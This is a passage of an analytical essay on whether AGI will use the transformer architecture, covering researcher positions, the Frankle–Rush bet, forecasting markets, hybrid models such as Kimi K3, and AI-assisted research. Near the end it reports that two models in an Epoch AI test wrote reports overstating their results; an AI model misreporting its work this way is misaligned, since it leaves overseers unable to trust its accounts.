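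Others think the missing piece is a better way of learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, cofounded Ndea to work on program synthesis, using a neural network to guide the search for a short program that explains a few examples. Ilya Sutskever, who led the work on the 2014 LSTM translator and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 podcast interview that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people do. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there.

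All three positions are compatible with an AGI that uses transformers. The network that guides Chollet's search could be a transformer, and a transformer's weights can keep changing if someone finds a good way to update them.

### A better curve or a local optimum

Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) with six others, disagreed about the transformer in a May 2026 debate. Kaiser asked anyone with a rival architecture to show a better scaling curve. Jones said the transformer might be a local optimum, meaning that small changes would make it worse but a very different design might be better.

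Kaiser's test is fair because the transformer itself passed it. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need hundreds of times more compute than a transformer at 2023 budgets. Published rivals to the transformer show real gains, but they are far smaller than that, and far smaller than what Altman bet on. The xLSTM had a lower loss than an older transformer design at equal compute, and the fit for Olmo Hybrid predicts that it would need 1.9 times fewer training tokens at 70 billion parameters.

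The test also favors the transformer in two ways. First, a convincing scaling curve requires many training runs, some of them large, and few people with an untested idea can pay for them. Second, most scaling curves plot average loss on ordinary text, which doesn't measure abilities such as learning an employer's procedures over six months. A network that could do this might still have an unremarkable curve.

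Jones's point is hard to test, since nobody can know what lies beyond a local optimum before finding it. Some evidence is consistent with it. Researchers have spent nine years adjusting data, chips and training recipes to suit transformers, and Olmo Hybrid did badly in competition math after post-training with a recipe made for Olmo 3. A more unusual design would probably suffer more, and its developers might drop it before learning whether the design or the recipe caused the problem. But the hybrids also show that developers can improve on the original design by changing it in small steps, at least in the choice of layers.

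In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, another of the eight authors, moved from Google to OpenAI to work on architecture. The move suggests that OpenAI expects further gains from architecture, but not that it expects to abandon the transformer. Shazeer's other well-known work includes the mixture-of-experts layer, sharing keys and values between heads, and SwiGLU, all of which are now common in transformers.

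### What the 2025 survey asked

Skeptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics.

In the question, "current AI approaches" covers training data, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as well as transformers, and "scaling up" suggests doing more of the same. Someone who expected AGI to be a transformer with a new way of storing memories could have answered "very unlikely". So could Hassabis, who is sure that foundation models will be a key component. The 76% is good evidence that researchers in early 2025 expected AGI to need new ideas, but it doesn't show what they thought about attention.

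### The wager and the markets

In 2022, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a more specific bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet that it will. Rush, a Cornell Tech professor, bet that it won't, although he had written *The Annotated Transformer*, a popular guide that explains the 2017 paper alongside working code. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he immediately saw that transformers were useful for translation but couldn't have foreseen how important they would become elsewhere.

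With less than a month to go, Frankle looks likely to win the bet. All 11 of the leading open-weight models on the September list use attention. But the models at the top of most benchmarks are closed. Unless OpenAI and Anthropic publish what layers their models use, whoever settles the bet will have to assume that Astra and Claude are transformer-like. A hybrid such as Kimi K3 would probably also qualify, because "transformer-like" is a loose term.

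Forecasting sites have similar questions. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, copies the wager's proposition. A 2024 Metaculus question by the forecasters will_aldred and elifland has the same deadline and is about whether transformers will lead most language benchmarks. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is about whether that model will have a transformer-like architecture, as judged solely by the market's creator. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* comes closest to the question of survival.

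| Question | Site | Date of forecast | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% |
| The same question | Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% |
| The Frankle–Rush proposition | Manifold | April 2026 | 64% |
| The best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | Manifold | September 2025 | 63% |
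| The first AGI is a transformer | Manifold | February 2026 | 44% |

The gap between 98% and 64% is odd, because the two questions are almost the same and the wager's "Transformer-like" criterion should be easier to meet. The growing use of hybrids in early 2026 may explain some of it. But only 19 people had answered on Metaculus, and traders on Manifold may not bother to correct a price for a play-money profit they can't collect for months. A gap this large is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

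One trader gave up a bet against transformers after coming to believe that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead, a reason unrelated to the quality of transformers.

The 44% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2049, because the market cancels all bets otherwise. Under Christiano's rule, if the transformer is the most likely architecture and has a 44% chance, safety researchers who study only transformers could gain a factor of at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, from knowing in advance which architecture AGI will use.

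### Whether Kimi K3 would count

The 44% depends heavily on the market's definition of a transformer. A model qualifies if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention. Models that rely mainly on recurrence, convolution or state space layers such as Mamba do not qualify. A hybrid qualifies only if its attention layers contain more than half of the parameters in the layers that move information between tokens.

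Kimi K3 is hard to classify because its 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers are linear attention by origin and name but are also recurrent, since they update a fixed-size state at every token.

| Definition | Layers of K3 that count | Is K3 a transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sense | 24 of 93 | No, if we count layers |
| Broad sense | 93 of 93 | Yes |
| Component | None by themselves | Only if the whole system also contains a separate transformer |
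| Market, with Kimi Delta Attention as linear attention | 93 of 93 | Yes |
| Market, with Kimi Delta Attention as recurrence | 24 of 93 | Probably not |

In the last row, K3 could still qualify if its 24 latent attention layers had more than half of the relevant parameters. Each would need about 2.9 times as many as each of the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers.

The first reading of the market's definition is more natural, because the definition names linear attention. That reading gives the same answer for K3 as the broad sense does. However, it would exclude NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has far more Mamba-2 layers than attention layers, even though the Mamba-2 update is linear attention with a decay factor. Two AGIs with nearly the same equations could resolve the market in opposite ways because their layers come from different lines of research.

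If the architecture is secret or the case is unclear, the market resolves according to how the developer describes the model. A developer could therefore change the result from yes to no by advertising its AGI as "post-transformer". OpenAI's use of the name GPT, in which the T stands for "transformer", might have the opposite effect.

The market's rules also classify a system with several models by the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. An AGI with a recurrent language model and a transformer for video would count as a no, even though it contains a transformer. The probability that the transformer survives as a component should therefore be higher than 44%, and perhaps much higher, since so many image, video and robot models are transformers. The probability of survival in the strict sense should be lower than in the broad sense, because any system that meets the strict definition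 also meets the broad one.

### The record of 2026

AI's achievements in 2026 are the best reason to think that AGI needs no new paradigm. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. That month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), and in November OpenAI's AI found the exponent of matrix multiplication. In software, AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

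This has made much of the earlier skepticism outdated. The AAAI respondents answered before any of it happened. As recently as January 2026, Hassabis said that AI systems were nowhere near true invention, however many Erdős problems (a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) they solved. An unexpected algorithm that refutes a famous conjecture is harder to dismiss than those solutions, even if it isn't a new theory of physics.

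The record in mathematics and programming is weaker evidence about the missing abilities Hassabis lists. A machine can check proofs and programs, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and a model can work on them without remembering what it did last month. Success at these tasks doesn't show that the same methods will produce an accounts assistant that learns on the job or a robot that controls its body as well as an athlete does.

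These results are ambiguous evidence about architecture because neither company has published the layers of the systems that produced them. If the systems are ordinary transformers, softmax attention has advanced very far. If they are mostly recurrent, the transformer in the strict sense had already been replaced at the frontier when these results appeared.

### Switching costs and the base rate

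Developers have strong reasons to keep their current architectures. A new kind of layer needs fast GPU code, serving software and new training recipes. Designs that run poorly on current chips face a further disadvantage, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Moonshot, for example, had to write new software so that Kimi K3 could reuse earlier computation on the same text.

But these costs depend on how different the new design is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed little extra training to turn a transformer into a hybrid. A design that couldn't reuse a transformer's weights would need a full pretraining run before anyone knew whether it was better. The costs therefore favor gradual change over sudden replacement and make it likely that the first AGI will be recognizably descended from today's models. This supports survival in the broad sense more than in the strict one.

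History gives a poor base rate, because there are so few cases. In machine translation, LSTMs began to beat systems built on phrase tables in 2014, and transformers beat LSTMs in 2017. That makes two replacements in about three years, followed by none in nine. A crude rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed for cases where we know only that something has lasted t years, gives the chance that it will last another s years as

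t / (t + s)

Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years for AGI. With t = 9, the transformer would have a 64% chance of lasting another five years and a 47% chance of lasting another ten. If AGI comes by 2028, as Altman expects, the transformer's chance of lasting until then is about 82%. These figures are close to the market prices, but the agreement is not very reassuring, since the rule ignores everything we know about architectures.

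It also assumes that replacement is a single event. Five of the 11 leading open-weight models already have about three recurrent layers for every attention layer, so part of the field has replaced the transformer in the strict sense, though nothing has replaced it in the broad sense yet.

### How long a successor would take

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. As his readers summarize the argument, the leading companies are content to scale because scaling still works. If it stopped working, they could all redirect their researchers and computers to finding a new paradigm at the same time, and they would probably find one if it exists.

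One reader made a similar argument about continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after release. A company that trains a new model every couple of months has little reason to build this in, because each customer's version would have to start over with every upgrade. On this view, models lack continual learning partly because it hasn't been worth the effort, and it could arrive fairly quickly once it is.

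Alexander is right that the past rate of discovery is a poor guide if research effort is about to multiply. Developers can also adopt a discovery quickly. Alibaba first used Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next in 2025, and a year later three of its models with such layers were on the list of leading open models. But more effort doesn't guarantee a discovery. Most of the algorithms behind deep learning existed for decades before suitable chips did, and more researchers couldn't have trained a large language model in 1990. Alexander's argument therefore shows only that a delay could be short.

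AI could shorten it further. Altman expects models to help find the next architecture. As an early example of AI-led design, Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs and sped up the training of Gemini. AlphaEvolve improved how an existing architecture runs but did not produce a new one. Dubach also takes the lower bound by Keles and colleagues as proof that the transformer's computing requirements are inherent, unless a conjecture in complexity theory is wrong. The conjecture turned out to be wrong in October.

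In October 2026, Epoch AI tested something closer to original research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

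The test involved a training method rather than an architecture, and one task can't show what models will do in a year. In mathematics, AI went from solving fairly obscure problems to refuting the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) within about ten months. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while the value of an architecture may appear only at scale. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, for example, grew with the compute budget. An AI could test thousands of small networks cheaply and still have to ask for a very expensive training run to find out which was the successor.
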